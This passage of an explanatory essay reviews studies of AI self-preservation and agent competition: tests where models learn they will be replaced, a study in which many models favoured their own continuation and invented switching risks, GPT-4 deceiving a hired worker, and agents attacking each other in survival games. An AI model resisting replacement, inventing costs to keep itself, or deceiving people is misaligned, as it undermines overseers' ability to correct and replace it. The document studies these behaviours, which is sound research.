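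The other settings had more ordinary failures. In the group-booking test, an agent had usually received another user's request but often placed the order before reading it. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, while retrying alone fixed 46%. In the clinic, agents often offered urgent patients a later date or a place on a waiting list. Clearer booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the 84% for a single agent without those instructions. In the computing test, adding a leader to the Claude teams helped at every team size.

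Better instructions probably wouldn't have fixed so much if the agents had been determined to beat each other. But these users' aims left room for compromise, and Paliskara and colleagues cite work by Anthropic in which agents with incompatible goals readily escalated into a turf war.

### Facing replacement

In the tests that people cite most often as evidence of a survival motive, a model learns that its operators plan to replace it or shut it down. Hinton's story of the chatbot that copied itself came from one of these tests. According to Quanta Magazine, the testers told the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs and repeat it at every step, and said that nothing else mattered. In the magazine's view, the chatbot didn't care about being shut down until a human told it to care.

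The same essay describes an earlier case. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has often told audiences that GPT-4 tricked a human worker into solving a visual puzzle for it. GPT-4 did make up the excuse that it had poor eyesight, but the transcripts show that researchers had told it to hire a human, given it an account and a false name, and nudged it when it lost track of the task. OpenAI's published account omitted these instructions.

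Hinton replied that he had based his remarks on a paragraph in Anthropic's report on Claude 4, and he fell back on the any-mind claim. That claim doesn't require a neutral prompt, because testing whether survival follows from a goal means giving the agent a goal. But the testers also told the agent to ignore everything else, and the argument about relentless maximisers rests on the disputed premise that an agent would do so. The test can show what an agent might do if nothing else mattered to it, but not that ordinary systems are like that. It also can't show that the model worked out the need to survive unaided, because the planted email explained how to escape.

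In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". This rates the quality of the evidence, not the chance of disaster. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. Uuk and colleagues add that a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities might be too dangerous to run.

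A later study, *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026), dropped the order to pursue a goal at all costs. It asked 23 models whether an organisation should keep its present AI system or switch to a new one with slightly better test scores. Each model considered 1,000 such cases twice, once in the role of the present system and once in the role of the replacement. A model whose advice depended only on the scores would give the same advice both times. The researchers counted how often each model recommended the system whose role it was playing.

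Thirteen of the 23 models did so in more than 40% of cases. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 78% for a version of Grok 4. When models played the present system, they often invented risks and switching costs, then dismissed the same costs when they played the replacement. The bias was strongest when the two scores were close, which made either choice easy to defend, but it also appeared in a variant where the present system was a known security risk.

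To check whether models simply argue for whichever side they are on, the researchers also asked them to decide as an outsider. The models' advice when playing the replacement mostly matched their decisions as an outsider, but the most biased models departed from those decisions when they played the system facing removal. This suggests that the bias is specific to facing removal, although models could have learned it from human stories about people who are about to lose their jobs.

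Models also judged real products identified by name. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 89% of the time, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time. Either replacement would end its service, so the gap looks more like brand loyalty, or a broad sense of self, than fear of being retired. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores, so its excellent result in the main test may partly reflect excessive deference.

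The critics in Quanta Magazine were therefore right about the test behind Hinton's story, but models can favour their own survival even when they aren't told to pursue a goal at all costs. The models in this study only gave advice and took no action to avoid replacement. Mitchell, who thinks such systems are role-playing, told the magazine that a role-playing system with access to a bank account could still do catastrophic harm.

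### Imitation, reasoning or obedience

A model that attacks a neighbour or resists replacement might be imitating human stories, reasoning from the goal it was given, or obeying its prompt. Under each explanation, a different change to the experiment would alter the behaviour.

**Imitation.** If models copy what people write about threatened characters, changing the training text should change their behaviour even when the prompt stays the same. Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from a model's training text, and the model then chose options such as avoiding shutdown less often. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) did roughly the reverse, training models on replies in which an assistant cites its unfinished work and its relationships with users as reasons not to shut it down. It then tested the models in conversations about 36 new situations,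 including shutdown and replacement. In one example, the model clearly argued for its own survival but didn't refuse or deceive anyone. These studies suggest that models can learn self-preserving choices and arguments from text, but they don't test whether a model would act on them when resources run short.

Masumori and Ikegami made a weaker version of the change by telling agents that they were in a game. This changed the kind of story but not what an agent would gain by attacking, and two of the three models that had attacked became less aggressive. The persona account would predict this, since a stranded survivor and a player in a game are different characters.

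If a model seeks resources or survival because they serve its goal, it should stop when they no longer do. The treasure test could have tested for this if the agent had been certain to finish the task before the poison killed it. As designed, the test can't distinguish fear of death from a wish to complete the task. The two-agent trials assigned no goal, so pursuit of an assigned goal can't explain GPT-4o's attacks, unless the model took the rules about death as an implied instruction to stay alive.

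Migliarini and colleagues came closer by telling a model to put the company's interests above its own. They tried this and several other additions on two versions of Qwen3-30B, one of which reasons at length before it answers. These are the shares of cases in which the model favoured whichever system it was playing:

| Added to the prompt | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
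| Nothing | 77% | 33% |
| The other system is a competitor | 81% | 39% |
| The new system is a modified version of the old one | 68% | 17% |
| This is an evaluation | 79% | 20% |
| Put the company's interests above your own | 48% | 27% |
| Accept replacement | 32% | 3% |

The rate for the reasoning version varied by about 15 points between runs even with nothing added, so the smaller differences in that column may be noise.

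Reasoning at length reduced the bias in every row. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, favoured itself in 70% of cases with little reasoning and 38% with a lot. If these models favoured themselves because they had worked out that they must survive to reach their goals, more reasoning should have increased the bias. In this test, however, the better system serves the company, so a model that reasons well from the company's goal should step aside. A goal that only the present system could achieve might produce the opposite result. Some models may also have recognised the test and given the answer they thought the examiners wanted.

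If agents behave this way because they are obeying the prompt, removing or reversing the instruction should do the same to the behaviour. When Migliarini and colleagues left out the order to pursue a goal at all costs, the bias remained. Telling the model to accept replacement cut the bias by more than half in one version and nearly eliminated it in the other. Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer with selfish instructions, and their GPT-4o groups then preserved the resource less often.

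The version without long reasoning still favoured itself in a third of cases. Migliarini and colleagues think this reflects an objective that competes with instructions. But the version that reasoned at length almost always complied, so the first version may just have been worse at applying the instruction.

The explanations can also work together, since a prompt about dying agents may lead a model to draw on a human story. None of these studies varied all three factors (the training text, the goal and the instructions) in the same setting. An experiment that did, with two versions of each, would need eight conditions and many more trials than the two-agent test had. Reliably detecting a fall in the attack rate from 50% to 30% would take about 93 trials in each condition compared.
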